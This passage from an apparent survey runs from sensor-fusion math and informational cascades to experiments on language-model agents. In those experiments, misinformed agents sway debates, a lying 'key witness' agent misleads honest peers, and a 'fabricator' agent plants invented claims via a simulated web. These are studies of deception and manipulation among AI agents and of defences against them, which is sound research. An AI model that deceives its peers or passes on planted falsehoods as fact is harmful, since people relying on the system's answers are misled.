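
Engineers know this problem from sensor networks. In *Decentralized Data Fusion*, Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues call it "data incest" and say that tracking the shared information is generally cumbersome or even impossible.

A sensor's estimate of a position usually comes with a variance, the average squared error to expect. If two estimates have independent errors and variances P_1 and P_2, the standard rule combines them into one with variance P, where

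1/P = 1/P_1 + 1/P_2.

Two independent estimates, each with variance 1, combine into one with variance 0.5. If the second is a copy of the first, the formula for independent estimates still gives 0.5, but the actual variance is 1. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, warns that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails in groups of cooperating agents.

Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997, allows for any correlation between the two errors. It gives the estimates weights ω and 1 − ω, with ω between 0 and 1:

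1/P = ω/P_1 + (1 − ω)/P_2.

The combined estimate is x = P(ω x_1/P_1 + (1 − ω) x_2/P_2). When the quantity estimated is a single number, such as a distance, a short proof shows that its stated accuracy is never too high. Let e_1 and e_2 be the errors of the two estimates and e the error of the combined estimate.

1. From the formula for x, e/P = ω(e_1/P_1) + (1 − ω)(e_2/P_2).
2. The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, however e_1 and e_2 are related.
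3. So the average of e²/P² is at most ω/P_1 + (1 − ω)/P_2, which equals 1/P.
4. The average of e² is therefore at most P.

*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) proves the general result for several dimensions. The guarantee requires that the original estimates not understate their uncertainty. If a broken sensor reports a tiny variance, covariance intersection gives its estimate a large weight.

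This caution has a drawback when the estimates share only some of their measurements. Suppose two robots each average a private measurement with one they both received, and all three measurements have independent errors with variance 1.

| How to combine the two averages | Variance claimed | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|
| Count each of the three measurements once | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Treat the averages as independent | 0.25 | 0.375 |
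| Covariance intersection with ω = ½ | 0.50 | 0.375 |

The last two methods produce the same estimate, but the first of them overstates its accuracy and the second understates it. Counting each measurement once works better than either method, but it requires knowing which measurements the robots have in common.

For a single number, covariance intersection never gives a smaller variance than the better of the two estimates. In two dimensions, it can give a smaller total variance than either estimate. Suppose one robot's estimate has variance 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and the other's has the reverse. With equal weights, the combined estimate has variance 1.6 in both directions. If the two estimates were independent, a variance of 0.8 would be justified.

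Forsling and colleagues also simulate a road junction, where a car and a truck track a van and keep exchanging their estimates of its position. When the vehicles ignore the overlap, the car becomes too confident and gives too little weight to new measurements, so its estimate overshoots when the van turns left. With covariance intersection, this does not happen. The researchers show only one run but describe the results as typical.

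Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove that covariance intersection gives the best possible bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown, and give a counterexample showing that this need not hold for three or more. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), flying robots use the method to combine position estimates that may be correlated because of shared assumptions, shared observations or relayed messages. Ajgl and Straka write in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2024) that the theory is mature for fully unknown correlation, but that partly known correlation is still an active research area.

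The planner could similarly take a weighted geometric average of the odds. Two equally weighted reports at 4 to 1 would give 4^½ × 4^½ = 4, or odds of 4 to 1. This is right if one report is a copy of the other, and too cautious if they are independent. The proof above concerns squared errors, so it does not apply to these odds.

### Informational cascades

A group can avoid double counting and still settle on a wrong answer. Abhijit Banerjee described how this happens in 1992. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) described it independently. In these models, people choose one after another. Each person has some private evidence and sees the earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them. An informational cascade begins when someone's choice no longer depends on their own evidence.

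*Logical Models of Informational Cascades* (Baltag, Christoff and colleagues, 2013) analyses a version designed for laboratory experiments. A coin toss selects one of two urns. The white urn contains two white balls and one black, and the black urn contains two black balls and one white, so a drawn ball matches the urn's colour two times in three. People enter the room one at a time, draw a ball, look at it and put it back. Each then writes a guess about the urn on a board that everyone can see, and earns a reward only if the guess is right. Anyone who finds both urns equally likely guesses the colour of their own ball.

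1. The first person guesses the colour of the ball she drew, so everyone can infer it.
2. The second person does the same. If his ball matches hers, both point to the same urn. If not, the odds are even and he follows his own ball.
3. If the first two guesses are both white, the odds for the white urn are 4 to 1 before the third person draws. A black ball would only reduce them to 2 to 1, so she guesses white whatever she draws.
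4. Her guess therefore reveals nothing about her ball. The fourth person is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after that.
5. If the first two guesses differ, they cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first.

Suppose the urn is actually black. The first two people both draw white with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which starts a wrong cascade. They both draw black with probability 4/9, which starts a right one. With the remaining probability of 4/9 they differ, and the process starts again. Let w be the chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong urn. Then

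w = 1/9 + (4/9)w, so w = 1/5.

Adding more people does not help. Each pair has a 5/9 chance of starting a cascade, so on average only 3.6 people make guesses that reveal their evidence, whether the group has twenty members or a million.

If 101 people each guessed from their own ball without seeing the board, the majority would be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. A large group in a cascade is only slightly more reliable than a majority vote among five independent people, which is wrong 21 per cent of the time.

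A wrong cascade is also more likely if ties are settled by the coin toss that Bikhchandani and colleagues use than by Baltag and colleagues' rule. With the coin toss, the second person may copy the first despite having drawn the other colour, so two matching guesses are weaker evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula puts the chance of a wrong cascade with the coin toss at 2/7 here, or about 29 per cent. Baltag and colleagues call their rule a simplification that does not affect the likelihood of a cascade, and a cascade of some kind is certain in the long run under either rule.

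Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that cascades are fragile. Suppose a hundred people have guessed white, and the experimenter then shows everyone a black ball drawn from the urn. If the cascade began right after the first two guesses, the hundred guesses contain the evidence of only two balls. The black ball cuts the odds for white from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, and the next person will guess black if she draws a black ball. But double counting can make a fragile cascade very hard to break. If she had counted every guess as a separate ball, just ten white guesses would have given her odds of 1,024 to 1, and the black ball would have made almost no difference.

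### Does it help to know about cascades?

Baltag and colleagues tested whether clever people would notice the cascade and correct for it. They used a probabilistic dynamic epistemic logic, in which agents can reason without limit about each other's beliefs and about the procedure. The logic represents a draw as an event that only one agent can see, and a guess as a public announcement that the speaker considers one urn more likely. The announcement deletes the worlds in which the speaker does not consider that urn more likely.

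The first agent draws a white ball. The others must allow for either colour, so the model has four worlds, one for each combination of urn and ball. When she announces that the white urn is more likely, the two worlds with a black ball disappear, and everyone's odds for the white urn become 2 to 1. The second agent also draws a white ball and makes the same announcement, which raises the odds to 4 to 1.

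The third agent's draw again doubles the number of worlds. But this time she finds white more likely in all of them, with odds of 8 to 1 if her ball is white and 2 to 1 if it is black. Her announcement is true in every world, so it eliminates none of them. Baltag and colleagues prove by induction that the same happens with every later agent.

After the second announcement, it is already common knowledge among the agents that a cascade has formed, but they have no further evidence about the urn. An agent who then ignored the board would be wrong one time in three instead of one time in five. Baltag and colleagues compare this to a tragedy of the commons, because each agent does best by following the board, but the group needs some agents to ignore it.

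Baltag and colleagues show in a second logic that the same cascade occurs even if agents just count the pieces of evidence for each urn instead of calculating probabilities. They also discuss an experiment by Anderson and Holt in which the two methods can lead to different guesses. One urn held six white balls and one black, and the other held five white and two black. Someone with evidence of two white balls and one black should guess the second urn, because a black ball is twice as likely to come from it, while a white ball is only 1.2 times as likely to come from the first. Someone who just counts would guess the first, because there are more white balls than black. More of the participants' decisions fitted the probability calculation, but a notable share fitted counting.

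### When sharing helps

The agents write their conclusions on the blackboard but not their evidence. If each also wrote down the colour of the ball they drew, the hundred-and-first person could use all the earlier draws and her own. She would be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, as often as the majority in a secret vote of 101 people.

According to Baltag and colleagues, stating a probability is also enough in this example. The third agent in a white cascade gives the white urn a probability of 8/9 if she drew a white ball and 2/3 if she drew a black one. Her guess would be the same in both cases, but others can tell from the probability which ball she drew.

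Baltag and colleagues warn that cascades can still form when agents share only some of their evidence. Sharing all of it works if the agents are honest and rightly trust one another, but outside a toy example the number of potentially relevant facts may be unlimited. They therefore see some value in researchers who work alone for a time and ignore received opinion. This keeps the researchers' evidence independent, though it helps others only once they publish it.

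Sharing helps when the pieces of evidence are independent and the people who use them can see them. In the cascade, the draws are independent, but the group never sees most of them. If all 101 people instead reported the colour of the same ball, everyone could see 101 matching reports, but these would reflect only one draw, and the group would still be wrong one time in three.

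## Experiments on honest error among language-model agents

A language model writes a continuation of the text it is given. A language-model agent is a program that gives such a model a task and some information, then acts on what the model writes. When several agents work together, one agent's output often becomes another's evidence, so copied and repeated claims can cause the same problems as they do among robots.

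Here, an agent believes φ if it asserts φ or acts on it, whatever goes on inside the model. Such beliefs do not obey KD45. Most systems choose a model's words partly at random, so an agent may assert φ in one run and ¬φ in the next. Agents also fail to draw conclusions from what they know. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from digital forensics in which an examiner's reading of some file timestamps depended on an unsupported claim about Windows 10. Most of the models confirmed the reading, although they had enough knowledge to object.

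### Three ways to pass on a belief

Agents usually share beliefs through messages, a shared memory or a shared document store. Each channel resembles one of the transfer axioms, with i again as the receiver and j as the source.

| Channel | How it works | Closest axiom | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | The software copies j's output into i's input | Access, B_j φ → B_i B_j φ, followed by trust, B_i B_j φ → B_i φ | i sees only what j wrote, and adopts it only some of the time |
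| Shared memory | j writes a note in a common file, which i reads later | Inclusion, B_j φ → B_i φ | i may never read the note, or may ignore it |
| Shared retrieval store | The software searches a collection of documents and adds matching passages to i's input | Baltag and Smets's transfer after reading a database | i gets a few passages, not the whole database, and they may be false |

In the debates that Becker and colleagues ran, each agent received the task, the current draft answer and the messages from the previous two turns, and was then told to improve the draft and say whether it agreed. That input is much less than the complete view that the access axiom requires.

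A shared note is closer to inclusion if it doesn't record who wrote it. The reader gets φ itself instead of "j believes φ", and loses the chance to learn what j believes without agreeing with it.

Failures of logic can also protect an agent. Under Inclusion, a receiver with two contradictory sources becomes inconsistent, but a language-model agent that reads two contradictory notes may repeat only one of them, though it may repeat the other next time. Under the axioms, a belief always passes from source to receiver, but in experiments researchers can measure how often it does.

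### Three agents and a false passage

Becker and colleagues studied groups in which every agent tries to answer correctly but some have read something false. They used three sets of questions:

- **WinoGrande.** The agent fills a blank in a sentence with one of two options, using common sense.
- **ETHICS.** The agent judges whether most people would consider an action ethical.
- **Complex Web Questions.** The agent answers a factual question that takes several steps, such as which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855.

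The agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B, three models with freely available weights. For each of 1,142 questions, Llama generated a false statement that supported a wrong answer. Reading it lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler changed accuracy by at most 6 points, with one exception. Rewriting the false statement as a rumour, propaganda or satire made little difference.

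For the debates, the researchers kept only passages that two of the models judged to support a wrong answer, which left 395 questions. They put the passage into the role description of one, two or all three agents, without warning them that it might be false. The agents spoke in a fixed order and voted after the third turn, with up to two more turns to break a tie. In a second version, which the researchers call consensus, the last speaker's answer counted as the group's.

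The researchers also took the majority of three separate answers from the same model, with the same number of copies having read the passage. Comparing this majority answer with the debate's answer shows what the discussion adds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-OSS, where the debates used voting.

| Questions | Method | None misinformed | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
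| Complex Web Questions | Debate | 54 | 48 | 38 | 30 |
| | Separate answers | 52 | 48 | 24 | 19 |
| ETHICS | Debate | 89 | 73 | 53 | 43 |
| | Separate answers | 87 | 85 | 39 | 30 |
| WinoGrande | Debate | 85 | 74 | 59 | 48 |
| | Separate answers | 81 | 80 | 47 | 38 |

When no agent had read a false passage, discussion made little difference for any of the models. A single uninformed GPT-OSS agent given the debate's task instructions scored 53, 86 and 83 per cent on the three sets, almost as well as an uninformed group.

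With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than a vote on separate answers. On ETHICS it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points. When the agents answer separately, the other two outvote the misinformed one, but in a debate it can win one of them over.

With two or three misinformed agents, debate usually did better than separate answers, by up to 24 points. The exception was Llama on WinoGrande, where debate did worse however many agents had read the passage. Even after debate, groups of three misinformed agents scored 16 to 45 points below a single uninformed agent.

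### How answers spread in the debates

To test whether reading the false passage makes an agent unusually persuasive, Becker and colleagues looked at uninformed agents that disagreed with another agent on the first turn. They adopted the other agent's answer on the next turn in 10 to 32 per cent of cases when that agent was misinformed, and in 26 to 71 per cent when it was also uninformed. Part of the gap arises because an uninformed dissenter is usually right.

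The misinformed agent has more influence because it disagrees more often, and each disagreement is another opportunity for an agent to switch. On the first turn it disagreed with a given peer in 50 to 93 per cent of cases, compared with 7 to 39 per cent for an uninformed agent. Speaking order, which the trust axiom does not represent, also mattered. Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17 per cent when it spoke first.

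Discussion both corrected errors and spread them. In the ETHICS debates with one misinformed agent, that agent answered wrongly in 53 to 64 per cent of debates on the first turn and in 31 to 47 per cent on the third. Over the same turns, the share of uninformed agents answering wrongly rose from 16 per cent to between 26 and 31 per cent.

True information often spread better than false information. On WinoGrande, giving one agent a relevant true passage produced 48 to 81 per cent of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage caused 25 to 28 per cent of the loss from giving it to all three. This is good evidence in favour of discussion among agents, though the difference was smaller on Complex Web Questions and disappeared there for GLM.

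The researchers also ran WinoGrande debates with five agents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under voting.

| Model | None misinformed | One | Two | Three | Four | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85 | 76 | 65 | 62 | 52 | 50 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 75 | 68 | 59 | 45 | 45 | 37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79 | 78 | 67 | 65 | 55 | 51 |

If the groups had only counted initial opinions, we might expect scores to drop most between two and three misinformed agents, when the misinformed become the majority. Only GLM's scores follow this pattern. They are somewhat low because the software couldn't read some of GLM's final answers. When the last speaker decided, GLM scored 85 per cent with no misinformed agents and 44 per cent with five.

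Uninformed majorities rarely corrected misinformed agents. Only 10 to 36 per cent of misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. With Llama, the figure rose from 15 per cent with two uninformed peers to 36 per cent with four, but the other models showed no clear benefit from a larger majority.

A one-sentence warning that extra information might be unreliable helped more. When all three agents in a debate were misinformed, the warning raised accuracy under voting in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, by up to 18 points. It did not significantly reduce accuracy when the extra information was true. Adding a verifier agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, perhaps because the agents had already committed to an answer.

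These debates show the effect of particularly misleading passages. On the two-option questions, the passages that the researchers left out lowered a single agent's accuracy only one-seventh to one-third as much as the ones they used. GLM and GPT-OSS also helped select the passages on which the researchers later tested them, although the models ranked the same in susceptibility when only the other model selected the passages.

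### A model of collective hallucination

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, describes the spread of errors with equations. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. Agents sit in a network and answer the same question over several rounds, and each agent's output becomes part of its neighbours' input in the next round. The probability that agent i adopts a claim from agent j is

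P_ij = σ(β_1 c_j − β_2 D_ij + β_3 S_ij).

Here c_j is j's confidence in the claim, D_ij is how much the two agents disagree, and S_ij is the influence that j's position in the network gives it over i. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and the three β coefficients set the weight of each factor.

Let H_i be the share of agent i's claims that are hallucinations. The model predicts the next round by

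H_i(next) = Σ_j P_ij H_j + new errors.

Suppose every adoption probability is 0.3 and no new errors appear. In a ring of six agents, each with two neighbours, the share of hallucinations is multiplied by 0.6 every round and shrinks toward zero. If all six agents hear each other, each has five neighbours and the share is multiplied by 1.5 every round, so adding connections can be enough to make the error grow.

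The equation can describe only early growth, because a share cannot exceed 1. It also overstates how much repetition adds. An agent that hears one claim from five neighbours, with an independent 0.3 chance of adopting it each time, adopts it with probability 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83, whereas adding the five chances gives 1.5.

Jamshidi tested six agents, two each from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, on 1,317 factual questions. The agents exchanged answers for five rounds in a ring, a fully connected network or a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have many links. The next table comes from runs in which an attacker interfered. The reproduction number is the average of Σ_j P_ij over all agents, and the model predicts that hallucinations spread if it is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

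| Network | Hallucinations | Growth from first to last round | Reproduction number | Hallucinations with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.1% | 1.18 times | 0.86 | 5.2% |
| Fully connected | 12.6% | 1.37 times | 1.13 | 7.3% |
| Scale-free | 13.9% | 1.45 times | 1.21 | 8.6% |

The order of the networks fits the idea that links and hubs spread errors, but the experiment gives only weak support to the equation. Jamshidi does not report values for the β coefficients or compare predicted adoptions with observed ones. In the ring, hallucinations grew even though the reproduction number was below 1. New errors in each round could explain this, but Jamshidi does not separate them from copied ones. Another table gives a single agent a reproduction number of 0.34, even though it has no neighbours to adopt claims from.

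The runs without an attacker are the most relevant to honest error, and they showed no amplification. Hallucinations fell to 0.94 times their initial level in one table and were unchanged in another. The two tables also give different hallucination rates, 1.8 per cent in one and 0.6 per cent in the other. The paper's amplification figures therefore mostly concern planted falsehoods and a corrupted fact-checker.

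The defence checks claims against outside evidence, reduces the trust weight of agents that hallucinate, and disconnects agents whose hallucination rate exceeds a threshold. The trust weight is w_i = 1/(1 + λH_i), where λ sets how severe the penalty is. In the main comparison, the full defence cut hallucinations from 11.8 to 7.2 per cent and raised accuracy from 81 to 87 per cent. Checking claims was the most effective of the three measures and reduced hallucinations to 8.9 per cent on its own.

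All three parts depend on the checker, since the trust weights and the disconnections both use its verdicts. When Jamshidi randomly altered 30 per cent of those verdicts, the hallucination rate rose to 11.9 per cent, no better than the rate with no defence.

### Who talks to whom

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared communication structures directly. Seven agents judged whether each of 448 claims was true, and the researchers took the correct verdicts from the fact-checking site Snopes. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3, which are now old models.

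Each agent gave a verdict y, with 0 for "true" and 1 for "false", and a confidence p between 0 and 1. A formula then combined its verdict with those of its neighbours:

s_i = [α p_i y_i + (1 − α) Σ_j p_j y_j] / [α p_i + (1 − α) Σ_j p_j].

The agent's new verdict is "false" if s_i is at least 0.5 and "true" otherwise. The weight α sets how much an agent relies on its own verdict, from 0 (only its neighbours' verdicts count) to 1 (only its own counts). The researchers fixed α in advance, so they partly imposed conformity on the agents.

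In a star, six agents report to a hub, which gives the group's verdict after one round. In a hierarchy, reports pass through an intermediate layer first. In the other structures, each agent exchanges verdicts with two to six neighbours for up to ten rounds. The table shows GPT-4o's results with α = 0.75, the setting that most often worked best.

| Structure | Correct group verdicts | Average rounds to agreement |
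|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 78% | one round only |
| Star | 82% | one round only |
| Two neighbours each | 79% | 5.1 |
| Three neighbours each | 82% | 4.7 |
| Four neighbours each | 83% | 4.1 |
| Five neighbours each | 84% | 3.5 |
| Six neighbours each | 85% | 3.4 |

Agents with more links agreed faster and answered slightly more accurately. Accuracy rose for all three models when agents had six neighbours instead of two, including by 3 points for GPT-3.5 and 5 points for Llama. But Han and colleagues say only that their standard errors were below 9 points, so the errors could be larger than the gains.

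Self-reliance seems to have mattered more. With six neighbours and α = 0, GPT-4o scored only 74 per cent. Han and colleagues also warn of "wrong-but-sure" cascades, in which a well-connected group confidently settles on the wrong verdict. These can occur even if dense networks raise average accuracy, because a dense network helps when the early majority is right but may leave few agents to disagree when it is wrong.

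The formula itself produces some of this effect. It adds up the neighbours' confidence instead of averaging it, so additional links make an agent less self-reliant even when α stays the same. Suppose an agent with α = 0.75 says "true" with confidence 0.9, and every neighbour says "false" with confidence 0.6. With two neighbours, s_i is 0.31 and the agent keeps its verdict. With six, s_i is 0.57 and the agent switches to "false".

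The formula can't explain all of the neighbours' influence. At α = 1 it gives the neighbours no weight, yet GPT-4o agents agreed after 2.9 rounds with six neighbours and 5.0 rounds with two. The neighbours must have affected the agents in some other way, probably through the text of their messages.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) also found that denser networks agree faster. Its agents had to settle on a shared word, and fully connected groups usually did so first. No word is correct in such a game, so this result is about the speed of agreement, not its accuracy.

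*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) measured how an agent's confidence changes when it sees its peers' views, using the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Despite its title, the paper's main finding concerns the averaging rules that researchers use to predict group opinion. These rules predicted individual steps reasonably well but got the group's final opinion wrong. That is a reason to be careful with equations like Jamshidi's, which repeat a simple step over many rounds.

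How often agents reuse each other's text may matter as much as the shape of the network. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), groups were better at filtering out errors that agents made independently, but errors often grew when agents kept building on each other's output. This matches the distinction between independent evidence and copies in the earlier probability examples.

### What a group's errors should be compared with

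Studies measure error amplification differently. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) divides the group's error rate by that of a single agent, so a ratio above 1 means working together adds errors. Jamshidi divides the hallucination rate in the last round by the rate in the first.

The two measures can give opposite results. In Jamshidi's main comparison, the undefended group's hallucinations grew by 34 per cent over five rounds, which counts as amplification on the second measure. But the group's overall rate was 11.8 per cent, against 13.1 per cent for a single agent, so the first measure is 0.90. It is unclear from the comparison whether the single agent also faced an attacker, so this is only weak evidence that the group did better.

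Even with one measure, the result depends on the choice of single agent. GPT-OSS debates on ETHICS had an error rate of 27 per cent when one of the three agents was misinformed. We can compare this figure from Becker and colleagues with three alternatives:

| Alternative to the debate | Its error rate | Debate's error rate divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that has not read the false passage | 14% | 2.0 |
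| Three separate answers, one of them misinformed | 15% | 1.8 |
| One agent with a one in three chance of having read it | 32% | 0.85 |

The debate makes twice as many errors as an agent with clean information, but fewer than an agent that runs the same risk of reading the false passage. A designer who can't tell which agents have read something false should use the second or third comparison.

Practical systems also divide up work and use tools, which these question-answering tests leave out. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues analyzed seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and found that the gains over a single agent were often minimal. The failures included agents working from conflicting assumptions and agents not passing on information that others needed, so a group can also fail because its members share too little.

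Discussion also takes more computation. In the experiments by Becker and colleagues, a three-agent debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, while three separate answers used 900 to 4,800. A designer who expects most agents to have good information can have them answer separately and vote, which uses fewer tokens and was at least as accurate in most of these tests. The extra computation for a debate is easier to justify when most of the agents may have read the same false source.

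## Deliberate deception through trusted agents

An attacker chooses which false claim to plant and which agent to plant it in, whereas an honest mistake can occur anywhere. Under inclusion, B_j φ → B_i φ, anyone who controls what the source j believes also controls what the receiver i believes. Under the trust axiom, B_i B_j φ → B_i φ, the attacker only has to make i believe that j believes φ.

Suppose the planner adopts beliefs from ten scouts, nine of which are careful and one of which believes every message it receives. When nobody is trying to deceive them, the gullible scout may be as accurate as the rest. But an attacker will send the false report to that scout, so the planner's safety depends on its most gullible source.

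The attacker can also deceive the planner without having its trust. Suppose the planner ignores strangers but the scout does not. A stranger tells the scout that a closed bridge is open, the scout repeats this, and the planner believes it because it came from the scout. If the planner trusts the scout without limit, it cannot suspect that someone has fooled the scout.

### Three kinds of deception

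When a receiver believes a report, it assumes that the source is sincere (it believes what it says) and competent (what it believes is true), and that the report came from that source. Each kind of deception breaks one of these assumptions.

| Case | Example | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A lying member | The scout knows that the bridge is closed and reports that it is open | Sincerity: Inf_ji φ → B_j φ |
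| An honest member fed false material | Someone gives the scout an old photograph of the open bridge, and the scout reports what it now believes | Competence: B_j φ → φ |
| An impostor | A stranger reports "open" in the scout's name | Identity: B_i Inf_ji φ → Inf_ji φ |

The last formula means that if i believes j told it φ, then j did tell it φ. Demolombe's derivation does not include this assumption. It requires only that i believes j informed it, so it also works when that belief is false.

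The planner ends up with the same false belief in all three cases, but it should respond differently to each. If the scout lied, the planner has good reason to stop trusting it. If someone deceived the scout, the scout is still useful on other subjects. If a stranger impersonated the scout, the scout did nothing wrong, and a planner that stops listening to it loses a good source.

### One liar among five witnesses

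In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage a single lying member can do. Groups of five agents had to work out where an object was at the end of a story. In one of the 120 stories, a turnip moves from a pantry to a box, then to a bottle, and then back to the pantry.

| Agent | What it saw |
|---|---|
| Amelia | Pantry to box |
| Ella | The turnip in the pantry at the start; pantry to box |
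| Mason | The turnip in the pantry at the start; box to bottle |
| Hannah | Box to bottle; bottle to pantry |
| Lucas | Bottle to pantry |

No agent saw every move, and Lucas could not know that his was the last. But Amelia, Mason and Lucas could work out the answer by combining what they saw. In every story, the four agents other than the "key witness" (here Hannah) had enough evidence between them to determine the answer, though none of them could be sure of it alone.

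The agents read each other's testimony, discussed it for three rounds and voted, with "unknown" as an option. In the honest version, everyone reported what they had seen. In the deceptive version, the key witness knew the answer and tried to stop the others from finding it. Hannah, for instance, claimed that the turnip had gone back to the bottle after Lucas moved it. In other stories, the liar claimed to have watched longer than it had, or presented an old report as a recent one.

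Yan and colleagues ran every story with groups of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok-4.5 agents. They counted a group as correct if at least three of the four agents other than the key witness chose the true location. Honest groups were correct in 72.5 per cent of runs, and groups with a liar in 14.2 per cent. When groups with a liar failed, about half settled on the location the liar gave, and the rest reached no consensus or voted "unknown". Of the three models, Grok-4.5 did best when every agent was honest and worst when one lied.

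About 85 per cent of the final gap between honest and deceived groups had appeared once the agents had read the testimony, before they discussed it. Discussion then raised the share of correct majorities by 11 points in honest groups and the share of majorities for the false location by 16 points in deceived groups.

Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the experiment's design. The agents knew that at most one participant might be unreliable, and Yan and colleagues checked that, once the key witness lied, the evidence fitted exactly two endings, one true and one false. An agent with only the shared testimony should therefore vote "unknown". A majority voted for the false location in a little over two-fifths of the deceived runs, and this share is a better measure of the harm than the fall in correct answers.

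Hannah's lie works partly because it does not contradict Lucas. Her invented move comes after his real one, so an agent that believes both will conclude that the turnip is in the bottle. Lies that added a move did more damage than the other two kinds.

### What honest agents repeat after the liar leaves

In another test with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion began. The remaining four agents reached the right answer in 93 of the 120 stories when it left no testimony, but in only 37 when it left false testimony, which was not much better than when the lying witness stayed and argued. In the last round, 273 honest agents still referred to the false testimony, and 197 of them accepted its conclusion.

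The honest agents also passed the lie on to each other. Yan and colleagues counted how many links separated a statement from the original testimony. When the liar stayed, agents that relied only on the false testimony were on average 1.0 links from it in the first round and 2.7 in the third. Agents that relied only on the true testimony about the last move were still an average of just 1.3 links from it in the third round. An agent at the end of a longer chain hears the lie from honest agents, which may make it look better supported than it is.

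The researchers also added three observers that had seen none of the events. When the observers read a finished discussion, they reached a correct majority in 32 runs and a false one in 18. The participants in the same discussions had reached 31 correct majorities and 51 false ones. When the observers took part in the discussion, false majorities fell by 90 per cent, but correct ones also fell.

The observers referred to both the true and the false testimony but rarely accepted either. They had no evidence of their own for choosing between the two endings, and the testimony usually supported the answer "unknown". Such observers are useful where a wrong decision is worse than no decision, but the group needs new evidence to find the truth.

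These were short puzzles with carefully structured testimony, and the researchers set the models to use little or no extended reasoning. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.5. The results show how a lie can spread through honest agents, but the percentages may not hold for current systems.

### Honest agents fed false material

Training a model not to lie protects its sincerity but not its competence, because it can still repeat a falsehood it believes. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, using agents that arranged meetings for professors and students. The agents refused when their owners asked them outright to lie. But when an agent's owner falsely told it that the other person's existing appointment had been cancelled, the agent passed this on as fact.

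When every agent ran on GPT-5.4, the deception succeeded in all runs. When one of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, it succeeded in 20 to 30 per cent of runs. The researchers had refined their false stories on GPT-5.4, so the lower rate may overstate how well Opus resists deception. Each percentage also seems to come from only about ten runs.

Some of the deceived agents acted on the cancellation even though they had noted that nobody had verified it. They could have asked whether the sender had the authority to announce it. For example, a course instructor may be entitled to announce a new deadline, but a student usually isn't.

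### Invented claims on a shared web

False material can also reach agents through a search engine. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 investigation into paid services that had published many articles online about a nonexistent smart wristband. Several AI assistants then recommended the wristband.

Yu and colleagues reproduced this on a simulated web. Each network had one "fabricator", whose task was to promote a false claim, and five honest agents, usually all running on the same model. In each of ten rounds, the honest agents searched the web, read messages from their neighbours, consulted their private memories, and said whether they accepted the claim. Those that accepted it published a supporting article for others to find.

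The 540 claims all concerned invented things, such as a new member of a real pop group. The table shows how many honest agents accepted them, averaged over three network structures.

| Model | Accepted without outside information | Accepted after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 85% |
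| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 95% |

The structure of the network made little difference to the final figures for most models. Which model plays the fabricator may matter more. In fully connected networks, Claude Opus 5 agents accepted 47 per cent of claims from a fabricator running on the same model, but only 10 per cent when the small Qwen3-8B played the fabricator. The 10 per cent figure comes from a sample of 100 claims.

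The false beliefs also affected later advice. When Yu and colleagues asked the honest agents for three recommendations, the invented item appeared in 13 to 76 per cent of answers, depending on the model and on whether the agents searched again.

The set-up makes acceptance likely because the background pages never mentioned the invented things, so every page about them supported the claim. Even a single false page among ten search results led Qwen3-8B to accept 88 per cent of claims. Real falsehoods often compete with accurate pages on the same subject. It is also fairly reasonable to believe an article about a pop group's new member when nothing contradicts it. But four Qwen models also accepted 82 per cent of the impossible claims, which broke a mathematical definition or a law of physics and were much less reasonable to believe.

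### Memory, search and correction

To test whether false beliefs last, Yu and colleagues removed the fabricator after five rounds. Over the next five rounds, the rate at which Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B agents accepted the false claims changed by less than one percentage point at each of four levels of plausibility.

This does not show that memory kept the beliefs alive, because the fabricator's articles stayed on the web. The researchers compared the channels by switching some of them off for Qwen3-8B:

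| What the agents could use | Claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Memory only | 7% |
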